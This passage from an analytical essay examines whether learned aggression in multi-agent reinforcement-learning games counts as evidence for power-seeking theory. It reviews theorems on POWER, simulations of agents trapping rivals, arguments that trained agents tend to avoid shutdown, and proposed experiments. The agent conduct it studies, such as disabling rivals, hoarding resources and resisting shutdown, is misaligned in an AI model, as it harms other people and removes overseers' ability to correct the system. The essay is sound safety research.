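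Which explanation is right matters for predicting attacks, though it makes little difference to someone whose job another agent has stopped. In Gathering, an experimenter who knows the payoffs can reasonably guess when agents will fire. With a language model, the same payoffs can lead to an attack under one description and to sharing under another, so an attack rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

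## What does the theory of power-seeking predict when agents share a world?

Some things, such as money and staying alive, are useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligent agents with very different final goals would therefore probably pursue some of the same intermediate ones, which AI safety researchers call convergent instrumental goals. If so, agents that share a world might come into conflict even if they are indifferent to each other.

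Researchers have proved that many goals favour keeping options open. They have also proved that players with directly opposed goals share a limited amount of power when each plays as well as it can against the rest. But for agents with unrelated goals, the evidence comes from a few small simulations.

### One agent and its options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves its results for a single agent that always acts optimally for its reward function. Suppose such an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to two connected rooms, either of which the agent can settle in. There are six ways to give the three rooms rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step. The best room is on the right in four of them and on the left in two, so a patient agent should go right under twice as many reward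 functions.

The general proof uses the same kind of count. If a reward function favours the choice with fewer options, swapping rewards between states produces another that favours the choice with more. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Shutdown is an extreme case because it leaves the agent in a single state forever. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's usual score.

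Turner and colleagues measure an agent's options with a quantity they call POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent could expect starting from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 0.5. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. With ten states to choose from, its POWER is about 0.91.

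Turner and colleagues' theorems can cover a world with other agents only if those agents follow fixed rules, as the ghosts in Pac-Man do. In such a world, if disabling another agent led to a larger set of lasting options, most reward functions would favour disabling it. But the theorems don't establish that disabling others has this effect. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

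### Players with opposed goals

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the POWER measure to games with several players. A player's POWER is how well it could do with its best reply to the other players' fixed strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. For instance, a member of a project team has a lot of POWER if the others will do whatever that member wants, and very little if they are determined to sabotage the project.

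One theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, a simple example, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins a prize of 1 if the coins match, and Bob wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, Ann wins every time, so her POWER is 1. Bob's POWER is also 1, because he could win every time by switching to tails. Their POWER adds up to 2, although there is only one prize. At equilibrium, each player shows heads at random half the time. Neither can then win more than half the rounds, so each has a POWER of 0.5, and the sum is 1.

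The proof starts from the fact that the best payoff a player could get against the others' strategies is at least as high as its actual payoff. The best payoffs therefore add up to at least as much as the actual ones, whose total is fixed. The two sums are equal only if every player is already getting its best payoff, which is the definition of equilibrium.

Stavrianos and Turner suggest that power therefore becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take their opportunities. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this happens at every step, as a few more cases of matching pennies show.

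| Ann's strategy | Bob's strategy | Ann's POWER | Bob's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads 60% of the time | Heads 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Heads 60% of the time | Always tails | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Heads 50% of the time | Heads 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, Bob always shows tails and wins 60 per cent of the rounds, up from 50 per cent in the second. But this makes him predictable, so Ann could now win every round, and the sum of their POWER rises from 1.1 to 1.6. Bob's better results don't increase his own POWER, because a player's POWER depends only on what the others do. Scarcity is guaranteed only once nobody plays in a way that the others could exploit.

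A commenter on the post, adamShimi, objected that the theorem restates something obvious, since in a constant-sum game one player's better play leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that the result hadn't been obvious beforehand. Turner had expected the players' POWER to add up to the same total whatever they did, but the first row of the table shows that it doesn't. Turner also valued having a proof that uses the same notion of power as the single-agent theorems. This partly persuaded adamShimi.

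Both have a point. It takes some thought to see that two players can both be powerful in a game that only one can win. But the scarcity at equilibrium follows directly from the assumption that the payoffs have a fixed total, so the theorem doesn't show whether real agents face such a game.

The assumption requires the players' payoffs to add up to the same total for every combination of goals they could have. If Bob's goal could change while Ann's stayed the same, the total would change for at least some outcomes. In a two-player game, then, one player's goal can vary only if the other's varies with it, so that the two always want exactly opposite things. The theorem therefore doesn't cover players with unrelated goals.

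At the other extreme, Stavrianos and Turner suspect that players who all receive the same reward have as much POWER in total as possible. This seems to be true only if they also coordinate well. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose B, 1 each if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. If both choose A, neither can do better alone, so their POWER adds up to 2, rather than the 4 they would have if both chose B. For games where goals are neither fully shared nor fully opposed, Stavrianos described the scarcity of power as a conjecture.

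### A fast learner and a slow one

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, explored the middle ground by simulation. One of their two agents stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI, which they assume would learn much faster than people do. They train the agents in turn:

1. The human-like agent learns the best policy for a randomly drawn reward function, while the other agent moves at random.
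2. The researchers freeze that policy and train the AI-like agent against it, on a reward function of its own.
3. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions. For every combination of positions, they then calculate how much future reward each agent gets on average.

Those averages are the agents' POWER. The AI-like agent's average comes from the best possible policies against its opponent, while the human-like agent's comes from policies that it learned before the other agent became skilled and can no longer change.

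The simplest of these worlds was a three-by-three grid where the agents could pass through each other and share a square. When both agents always had the same reward function, every position was equally good for both, so their POWER had a correlation of 1. The human-like agent benefited slightly more from its partner's freedom to move than from its own. Its POWER was 0.921 when it was in a corner and the AI-like agent was in the centre, and 0.914 when they swapped places.

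When the two reward functions were unrelated, the correlation fell to about −0.5. The human-like agent now had the most POWER when the AI-like agent stood in a corner and it stood in the centre, where it had the most moves available. Harris and Suo call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default, because the agents tend to value opposite states as means to their goals even though the goals themselves are unrelated.

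To find out how similar the goals had to be to remove the effect, the researchers gave the agents identical reward functions in some cases and unrelated ones in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when they had the same reward function about one time in five, which gives a correlation of about 0.2 between their goals. This threshold depends heavily on how the researchers varied the similarity. Two agents whose goals always agree slightly could also have a correlation of 0.2, but they might need more or less agreement to avoid misalignment.

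Two agents' POWER can also be negatively correlated when one of them has little to gain from holding the other back. On the small grid, the AI-like agent's POWER hardly depended on where the human-like agent stood, so the AI-like agent would have gained almost nothing by driving the other into a corner. It did well when it was in the centre itself, and the human-like agent did worse as a side effect.

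### Blocking a corridor

Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open squares. They tested two discount factors, with and without a rule that the agents could not occupy the same square. Under this rule, an agent standing in a corridor blocks it. The agents' goals were unrelated in every run. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
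|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, but blocking had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. At a discount factor of 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of an immediate one, so an agent's next move matters far more than later ones. A neighbour in the way removes one of the options for that move. Both agents therefore had less POWER when they were side by side, and because they shared this disadvantage, their interests were less opposed.

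In the maze, unlike on the small grid, a far-sighted agent could benefit from restricting the other. The AI-like agent had its highest POWER when the human-like agent was inside the dead-end corridor in the upper right corner and the AI-like agent was close enough to block the exit. The human-like agent's POWER was much lower in the same positions.

This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9. Like tagging in Gathering, trapping the other agent takes effort up front, and most of the benefit comes later, for as long as that agent stays trapped. Harris and Suo noticed the change while trying different values and didn't publish those runs, so 0.9 is only a rough guide, and it presumably depends on the size of the maze.

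Harris and Suo measure how valuable the blocking position is, but they don't report how often the AI-like agent went there. High POWER in a position means that an agent starting there would do well on average over many goals, but it may not be worthwhile for an agent to go there from elsewhere. Turner and colleagues give an example of an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

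### Why unrelated goals still collided

On the three-by-three grid, the agents interfered with each other's goals even though they couldn't touch or obstruct each other. Harris and Suo explain in a footnote that this came from how they assigned the rewards. They drew a separate random reward for every combination of the two agents' positions, so each agent's reward depended partly on where the other one stood. For example, the human-like agent might get 0.9 for standing in the top left corner while the other agent is in the centre, but 0.2 for the same corner once the other agent has moved one square.

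Suppose instead that each agent's reward depended only on its own square. On a grid where the agents can pass through each other, neither would then affect the other, so each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. The correlation between their POWER over all 81 combinations of positions would be zero. The misalignment on the small grid therefore depends entirely on rewards that involve both agents' positions.

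Blocking the corridor would probably also be worth less to an agent that cared only about its own square. Trapping the human-like agent leaves only a few possible combinations of positions and gives the AI-like agent more control over which one occurs, but such an agent would gain little from that control. It would also have to stay near the exit to keep the other agent in, giving up better squares elsewhere. It might still benefit from having a rival out of its way, but the experiment doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of control.

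The choice of rewards is defensible for goals about the state of the world. An AI system with such a goal would care about what other agents do, much as someone who wants a town to look a certain way cares about what everybody else builds there. "Unrelated" goals of this sort are likely to clash because they are about the same world. The results apply less well to agents that care only about what they collect themselves, as in the apple games.

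Some of the human-like agent's loss may also come from freezing it, because it keeps following an outdated policy when the other agent starts to exploit its habits. Harris and Suo froze it to represent an AI that learns so fast that people seem to stand still. This setup is a poor model of two agents that keep adapting to each other. In early tests, the results also depended fairly strongly on how the AI-like agent behaved while the human-like agent was learning. Harris and Suo acknowledge that their conclusions rest on examples rather than a systematic study, but they expect misalignment by default to be a robust effect.

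### Can a ranking by power predict what an agent will do?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. If one position lets an agent bring about everything it could from another, and more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose the first, more powerful position. If that position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

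Most choices, however, involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which option gives more power. In a case that uses one of Tarsney's proofs with four possible outcomes, an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, which makes the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

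| What the agent wants | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome (worth 0; the rest are worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one wonderful outcome (worth 1; the rest are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent takes the veto if its goal is easy to satisfy and the boost if its goal is hard to satisfy. Nobody can predict the choice without knowing which kind of goal is more common. Agents often face a similar trade-off with rivals. Driving a neighbour off its land gains the land but ends trade with the neighbour, so whether this increases an agent's power depends on the agent's goal.

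Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything is attractive whatever the goal. It should predict less in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life.

Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that the group would accept any topping anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. This resembles the first row of the matching pennies table, where both players have full POWER because neither does anything to stop the other. When agents want different things and won't defer, Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous, since one agent can get its way only if the others can't prevent it. But Tarsney offers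 no proof, and leaves open when disempowering others would itself be a convergent goal.

When agents share a world, having fewer options can even be an advantage. Turner mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can no longer swerve. In the version of Chicken described earlier, the other driver then gets 1 for swerving and 0 for driving on, so they do better to swerve, and the driver without a wheel gets 4 instead of the 3 they would get if both swerved. The multi-agent version of POWER leaves this out because it holds the other players' strategies fixed. Turner regards such moves as a separate problem, but they limit the theory, because "keep your options open" is safe advice only if nobody reacts to which options you have.

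### From useful goals to pursued goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical and distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help agents reach many different goals. A stronger claim is that agents will pursue power, and the strongest is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other things matter too. Similarly, an agent might benefit from disabling a rival and still not do it. The theorems assume that the agent maximises a single reward function, so any reason not to disable the rival would have to be part of that function.

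Thorstad also questions the counting behind "most reward functions". Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But a sensible agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the prediction is wrong and counting states is also a poor reason to expect agents to resist shutdown.

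One argument for survival avoids the objection because it doesn't rely on counting. Tarsney notes that an agent that survives can always do nothing, which, with some idealisation, has the same result as being destroyed. Survival therefore gives it at least as many possibilities as destruction. Similarly, an agent that is able to disable a rival can choose not to, so having the ability does no harm, provided that the agent gives up nothing for it and others don't respond to it. The argument doesn't extend to actually disabling the rival, because that rules out whatever the rival might have done for the agent. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow for the related point that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. The theory thus gives agents more reason to acquire the ability to attack than to use it.

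Thorstad's last objection is that swapping rewards between states reveals little about how real agents acquire their goals. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and so does training. In a note added to a later copy of the multi-agent post, Turner goes further, calling it a misconception that reward functions specify an AI's goals. On this view, reward shapes what an agent learns during training, and the agent may end up pursuing something other than reward.

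These objections don't affect the mathematics, which describes what would be best for an agent with a given goal. But they mean that we can't use the theorems to forecast behavior without evidence about what trained agents want. At most, the theory predicts that an agent has reason to weaken others if they affect something it cares about and won't defer to it, and if it can restrict them without giving up much itself. The far-sighted agent at the end of the corridor met these conditions, but largely because its designers had made it care where the other agent stood.

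## Is learned aggression evidence of power-seeking?

Learned aggression is so far weak evidence of power-seeking. The agents in Gathering and the commons-harvest game did learn to attack because it helped them reach their goal, which is part of what the theory of power-seeking predicts. But they all had the same goal, collecting apples, and the theory's main claim is that the same means would be useful for many different goals.

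### The case for a match

Agents in the Gathering game get no reward for tagging a rival, and Leibo and colleagues note that competition over the apples is the only possible motive for it. The agents learned to attack without being trained to, because they collected more apples with the rival gone. In the commons-harvest game, the only armed agent also held a territory, although it got no reward for holding land.

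Some differences between agents fit the theory too. Agents with a higher discount factor fired more, and in Harris and Suo's maze only a far-sighted agent gained by blocking the corridor. Agents with larger networks also fired more, which looks like a small example of an earlier conjecture, mentioned by Stavrianos and Turner, that agents don't fight over resources until they become sufficiently advanced.

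These similarities have more ordinary explanations, though. A higher discount factor favours any behaviour that gives up reward now for more later, including restraint. For an agent alone with the last apple in a patch, the apples that would grow around it are worth about 4 apples now at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.36 at 0.9, so only the far-sighted agent should spare the apple. Larger networks made the wolves in Wolfpack cooperate more. More capable agents seem to compete more only where competing is harder to learn than cooperating.

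### One goal or many

Gathering gives its agents only one goal, so it doesn't show that tagging a rival would be useful to agents with other goals. An agent rewarded for standing in a particular corner would gain little by tagging a rival elsewhere, and would lose time aiming. An agent rewarded for staying close to its rival would be worse off after removing it. An agent rewarded for leaving apples on the map would have a reason to tag its rival, since the rival eats them. We can't say in advance whether most goals would favour tagging, and nobody seems to have trained Gathering agents on enough different goals to find out.

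Tarsney argues that because Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of goals and environments, a result that depends on substantial assumptions about either gives it only limited support. Tarsney was writing about theorems, but the point applies even more strongly to an experiment with one goal in one game.

### Totals that change

The theorem about scarce power assumes that the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. No two-player social dilemma meets this condition, because mutual cooperation must give each player a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P), and therefore a higher total. In the commons-harvest game, Perolat and colleagues even found that the total harvest rose as the agents tagged each other more.

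Power can still become scarce even if its total isn't fixed. The table uses the invented Gathering payoffs from earlier, with apples as the only goal, so a player's POWER is the largest harvest it could get by changing its own policy while the other player's policy stays the same.

| Policies | Actual harvests | POWER of each player | Sum of POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both peaceful | 50 and 50 | 80 and 80 | 160 |
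| First tags, second is peaceful | 80 and 15 | 80 and 40 | 120 |
| Both tag | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 80 |

The sum falls by half as the players learn to tag, which resembles what Stavrianos and Turner call power-scarcity. But when only the first player starts tagging, its POWER stays at 80, because this measure depends only on what the other player does. Its harvest rises and its rival's POWER falls. By this measure, an agent that learns to tag disempowers its rival without gaining power itself. The commons-harvest game could work differently, since tagging there may increase what the remaining agents can collect.

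### Short removals and a ready-made weapon

An agent might still gain power briefly after a successful hit, because it has the apples to itself, which lasts 25 steps in the commons-harvest game. At a discount factor of 0.99, the next 25 steps make up about 22 per cent of the total weight the agent gives to the future, but at 0.999 they make up only about 2.5 per cent. A single hit therefore counts for proportionally less the further ahead an agent looks. The agent in the maze, by contrast, could keep its rival trapped for as long as it stayed by the exit.

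An agent also can't build on its victories. It can't trade apples for a stronger beam, and each new episode resets the game and brings back every rival. The agent keeps only its skill. Victories last longer in Melting Pot's *Territory* games, but those games reward owning land, so the agents are again fighting over what they are rewarded for.

The designers of Gathering also gave agents a beam to fire at each other. Firing is one of eight actions, so an agent choosing at random soon discovers it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that a demonstrated threat is weak evidence of existential risk if designers could easily fix it. A designer could easily remove the beam or subtract a point for each shot, as in Cleanup, but neither change would end the competition for apples.

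### From optimal agents to trained ones

The original theorems describe agents that act optimally, and Turner and colleagues left learned policies to future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that optimality isn't necessary. The tendency to seek power depends instead on retargetability, which means that changing an agent's settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

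The proof again relies on swapping values and counting the results. Suppose a Pac-Man player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and a decision procedure selects whichever outcome has the highest value. If death has the highest value, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes the procedure select that fruit instead, so two settings lead to survival for every one that leads to death. The argument applies to any procedure that can be redirected in this way, including many that are far from optimal, but not to one that selects death whatever the values are.

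Whether most reward functions favour firing depends on whether reward is assigned to actions or to outcomes. In Gathering, seven of the eight actions don't fire, so if reward were assigned to actions at random, most reward functions would favour not firing. Most would favour firing only if reward were assigned to outcomes and removing the rival made more outcomes available. Turner and Tadepalli draw the same distinction in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. Suppose the player will die unless it first climbs down a ladder. Most reward functions based on where the player ends up favour climbing down, but most based only on the first action favour one of the four other actions.

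The learning method matters too. *Montezuma's Revenge* has many more possible screens outside its first room than inside it, so most reward functions over the final screen favour leaving the room. But deep Q-learning, the method used in Gathering, explores too poorly to leave it, so changing how many points each collected item is worth can't redirect it outside. Turner and Tadepalli think Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for thorough exploration, probably can be redirected. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to train agents that seek power.

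Gathering was much easier to explore, since random shots hit the rival often enough for the agents to learn from them. That weak learners don't seek power is therefore poor evidence that stronger ones wouldn't. But the attacks in Gathering are also weak evidence for power-seeking, because they come from a single reward function and the theory is about proportions of reward functions. To measure a proportion, an experimenter would have to retrain the same learner many times with the rewards moved to different outcomes.

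### What training leaves open

Training also limits which goals an agent can plausibly have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider every goal under which an agent's behaviour in training would have been the best possible. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so heading there was equally good whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

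Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that a trained agent reaches a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. The values of these new states can't have affected its training. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the value of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can revisit gives a new goal that fits the training just as well. The new goal favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the high value repeatedly instead of once. If there are n states the agent can revisit, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when n is nine.

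The result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to pick that goal at random from all the goals that fit. Rewards can't be negative, and the discount factor must be high. The assumption of random choice seems the most doubtful, since training may make some goals much easier to learn than others.

The theorem covers one agent facing shutdown, so it doesn't predict whether an agent will attack a rival. The idea of training-compatible goals is still useful for Gathering. Because rivals there always competed for apples, an agent that fires at them may have learned to seek apples, to keep rivals out of view or to hit rivals. An experimenter could separate the first goal from the other two by placing a trained agent beside a rival that can't pick apples. An agent that learned only to get apples would gain nothing by firing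 at this rival, but an agent with either of the other goals would still have a reason to fire.

Even this assumes that the agent has a goal. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that mainly value their reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up trash may acquire routines for recognising trash, looking for it and putting it away, without valuing the reward. Similarly, an agent in Gathering may have a routine for turning towards a red shape and firing.

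Turner and Tadepalli say this caution applies especially to policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Expected reward guides a Q-learner's choices more literally, but the learner's predictions are stored results of past experience. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* that when an outcome loses its value, a planner changes its behaviour at once, while a "model-free" learner like this one has to experience the change repeatedly first. If apples suddenly became worthless, the agents in Gathering would probably keep shooting for some time.

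A habit of shooting can harm a rival as much as a plan can. But people worried about power-seeking expect an agent to switch methods when the first one fails. A planner that lost its beam could block a doorway instead, while a Q-learner would have to discover blocking by trial and error, as it did when it learned to use the beam.

### Could computing time play the part of apples?

A defender of the comparison can reply that agents with different goals may still need the same resources. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that AI systems with badly specified objectives will take resources from people, since "there are only so many resources to go around". On this view, the apples stand for energy, money or computing time. Gathering's direct reward for apples then matters less, because agents with other goals would compete for such resources too.

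A 2015 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Thorstad describes, makes this more precise. One agent divides a stock of resources among the regions of a universe to maximise the total value across all of them. It drains a region whose condition is irrelevant to its goal if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. Agents with different goals would drain different regions for the same reason. But the model has only one decision-maker, so taking resources never involves a fight. It therefore leaves out what an agent loses by fighting, which determined whether tagging was worthwhile.

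The reply also depends on how much of the resource each goal requires. An agent in Gathering never has enough apples. Two agents whose tasks each need 10 hours of computing time have no reason to fight if 20 hours are available, but they do if only 15 are. Shared needs are therefore a good reason to expect conflict between agents with different goals only when there is less of the resource than they can use.

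In the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents working for different users faced a shortage of computing budget. This makes the experiment a better analogy for shared needs than the apple games. It is less useful as a test of what agents learn from reward, because its agents were language models that had already been trained extensively.

Defenders can also reasonably answer the complaint about the beam by pointing out that agents don't need a special weapon, since real systems often let users cancel each other's jobs, delete shared files or book every meeting room. In the maze, an agent could obstruct another just by standing in a corridor. The opportunity to attack in Gathering is therefore fairly realistic, although we can't infer from this how often agents would take it.

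Thorstad also objects that power-seeking theorems tend to describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation. The Gathering agents had neither. Language models can reproduce many human moral judgements, so they might respond differently to similar incentives. But they might also understand that sabotage is wrong and still do it, so whether they behave differently needs testing.

### A test that could tell them apart

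A better experiment would reward agents for different things while making them depend on a common supply. Suppose each agent earns reward for arranging coloured tiles in its own pattern, and every move uses energy from a shared source, but energy itself earns no reward. The experimenters would draw several hundred sets of goals at random and train a new group of agents on each set. They could then test the theory's prediction about the share of goals under which agents learn to attack. If agents learn to attack under most goals, attacking is useful for much more than getting a rewarded good.

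The experiment should vary two kinds of goal similarity separately, because "more correlated goals" would otherwise predict both more fighting and less. Two agents that each want to eat red berries come into conflict because they have the same taste, and the apple-eaters conflict for the same reason. Two agents that both want the whole field to be red can help each other. Harris and Suo's identical reward functions were of this second kind, so the agents' interests aligned as their goals became more alike.

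The experiment should also vary how long a removal lasts, from 25 steps to the rest of the agent's life, and let winners keep what they gain. If agents attack mainly to gain lasting control, attacks should rise as removals get longer. But attacks would probably also rise among agents that only seek more energy, so this change alone wouldn't distinguish the two motives.

Experiments would be more informative if they also gave agents a harmless way to gain power. Suppose two agents each have two rooms they can settle in, which gives each a POWER of 0.67 by the formula described earlier. Attacking lets an agent use all four rooms, which raises its POWER to 0.8, and leaves its rival stuck in one place with 0.5. Fetching a key takes just as long and opens two unused rooms, which also raises the agent's POWER to 0.8 but leaves the rival at 0.67. If agents attack when there is no key but fetch it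 when there is one, they were probably attacking to gain options. If they still attack when there is a key, they may have learned a habit, or they may expect the rival to get in their way later.

Finally, the experimenters would measure POWER around each attack:

1. Save the state of the game just before the decisive shot.
2. Make two copies, one in which the shot hits and one in which it misses.
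3. Hold the other agents' policies fixed, draw many reward functions, and calculate the best return the attacker could get under each one.
4. Compare the averages in the two copies, then do the same for the target.

Comparing a hit with a miss is better than comparing before and after an attack, because the attacker may also have moved to a better position while lining up the shot. The test should include some attacks that bring immediate reward but reduce POWER, for example by locking the attacker in a dead end with a pile of food, and others that do the opposite. Without such cases, an agent that pursues reward and one that pursues options would usually behave the same way.

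The answer would depend on which reward functions the experimenters sample. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) calls this choice a known weak point of the power-seeking theorems and defines power without it. That definition is for a human with one known set of preferences who receives messages from an AI adviser, so it wouldn't carry over unchanged, but its requirement that measured power be exactly zero when an agent's influence changes nothing would. In the proposed test, a shot at an empty square should therefore affect anyone's POWER only through the time it wastes. Repeating the calculation with several sets of reward functions would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

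### Berries in different colours

Some games already give agents different preferences. In Allelopathic Harvest, which Köster and colleagues used, 24 agents eat berries of five colours. Each agent gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents can recolour unripe berries with a planting beam and temporarily remove one another with a second beam.

A berry ripens faster the more berries on the map share its colour. If the rate is proportional to their number, as in the version by Agapiou and colleagues, a field of one colour ripens five times as fast as an even mixture. An agent that eats a fixed share of the berries that ripen would then get 5 points from a field in a colour it doesn't prefer, or 10 from one in its favourite colour, for every 1.2 points it would get from a mixed field. All the agents gain if the group settles on one colour, but they prefer different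 ones. Köster and colleagues found that agents did settle on shared colours, sometimes against their own preference.

The agents' interests in the game partly align and partly conflict, and a single correlation describes this badly. Two agents with different favourite colours would both do far better with any single colour than with a mixture, even though their tastes across the five colours have a correlation of −0.25, which suggests a mild conflict. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a version in which agents that prefer red berries and agents that prefer blue ones compete by blocking each other.

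Allelopathic Harvest still rewards every agent for eating berries, so it can't show that agents with unrelated goals would fight, but it could help separate two motives for attacking. An agent might hit whoever is about to eat a nearby berry, which would be competition over food, or whoever is planting a colour it doesn't prefer, which would be closer to a struggle for control over what grows across the whole field. Köster and colleagues varied how strongly agents preferred their own colour and studied the effect on conventions. Recording whom the agents hit at each preference strength would help tell the two motives apart.

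### Measuring power directly

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, come closest to measuring power before and after an agent learns. They trained an AI assistant to help a simulated user in a small grid world that also contained a bystander. The assistant could move boxes, which could block either person's path. It had no weapon, and its training took no account of the bystander.

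Yang and colleagues measured empowerment, which is how much a person's actions affect where things end up. If a bystander picks equally among four moves that lead to four different states, empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes leave only two possible results, equally likely, it is 1 bit, and if every move leads to the same state, it is 0. They compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with its empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even on the same maps, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

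This is good evidence that an agent can take away another's options without a weapon or any reward for doing so. It is weaker evidence that power is useful for many goals, because Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for increasing the user's empowerment, much as agents in Gathering were rewarded for collecting apples. The user and bystander also followed fixed policies, so the bystander couldn't learn to avoid the assistant or push back. Any loss counts as disempowerment under the definition, so the percentages don't measure how serious the losses were.

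Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measured the power of one learner over another. An agent's power over its partner is the amount by which it could reduce the partner's total reward by choosing the most harmful action for a single step. They then trained agents to maximise

task reward − λ × the partner's power over the agent,

where λ sets how much the agent gives up to be less exposed. In a simple example, one action earns 3 but lets the other player reduce that to 0, and another earns a safe 2. The first is worth 3 − 3λ, so the safe action is better once λ exceeds 1/3.

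Li and Dennis tested this in a cooking game where two agents shared the reward for making soup. Using the pot between them was quicker, but either agent could ruin the other's soup there by adding the wrong ingredient. Each agent also had a private pot further away. Li and Dennis tried two training methods with λ = 0.25. SBPR sometimes replaced the partner's action with a harmful one, and PRIM subtracted the penalty directly.

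| Training | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

With PRIM, the agents gave up about 10 per cent of their reward and reduced their exposure by about 60 per cent. Agents trained only on the task accepted a partner's power over them because it made cooking faster. That was reasonable with a partner that shared their reward and had no reason to sabotage them, so the result doesn't show how competing agents would behave.

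Li and Dennis proved that suitable equilibria also exist for games with conflicting rewards, but they ran experiments only on cooperative games. Their measure would suit the commons-harvest game. Unlike a count of shots or the peace score, it would register the threat from an armed agent standing at a doorway even if that agent never fired.
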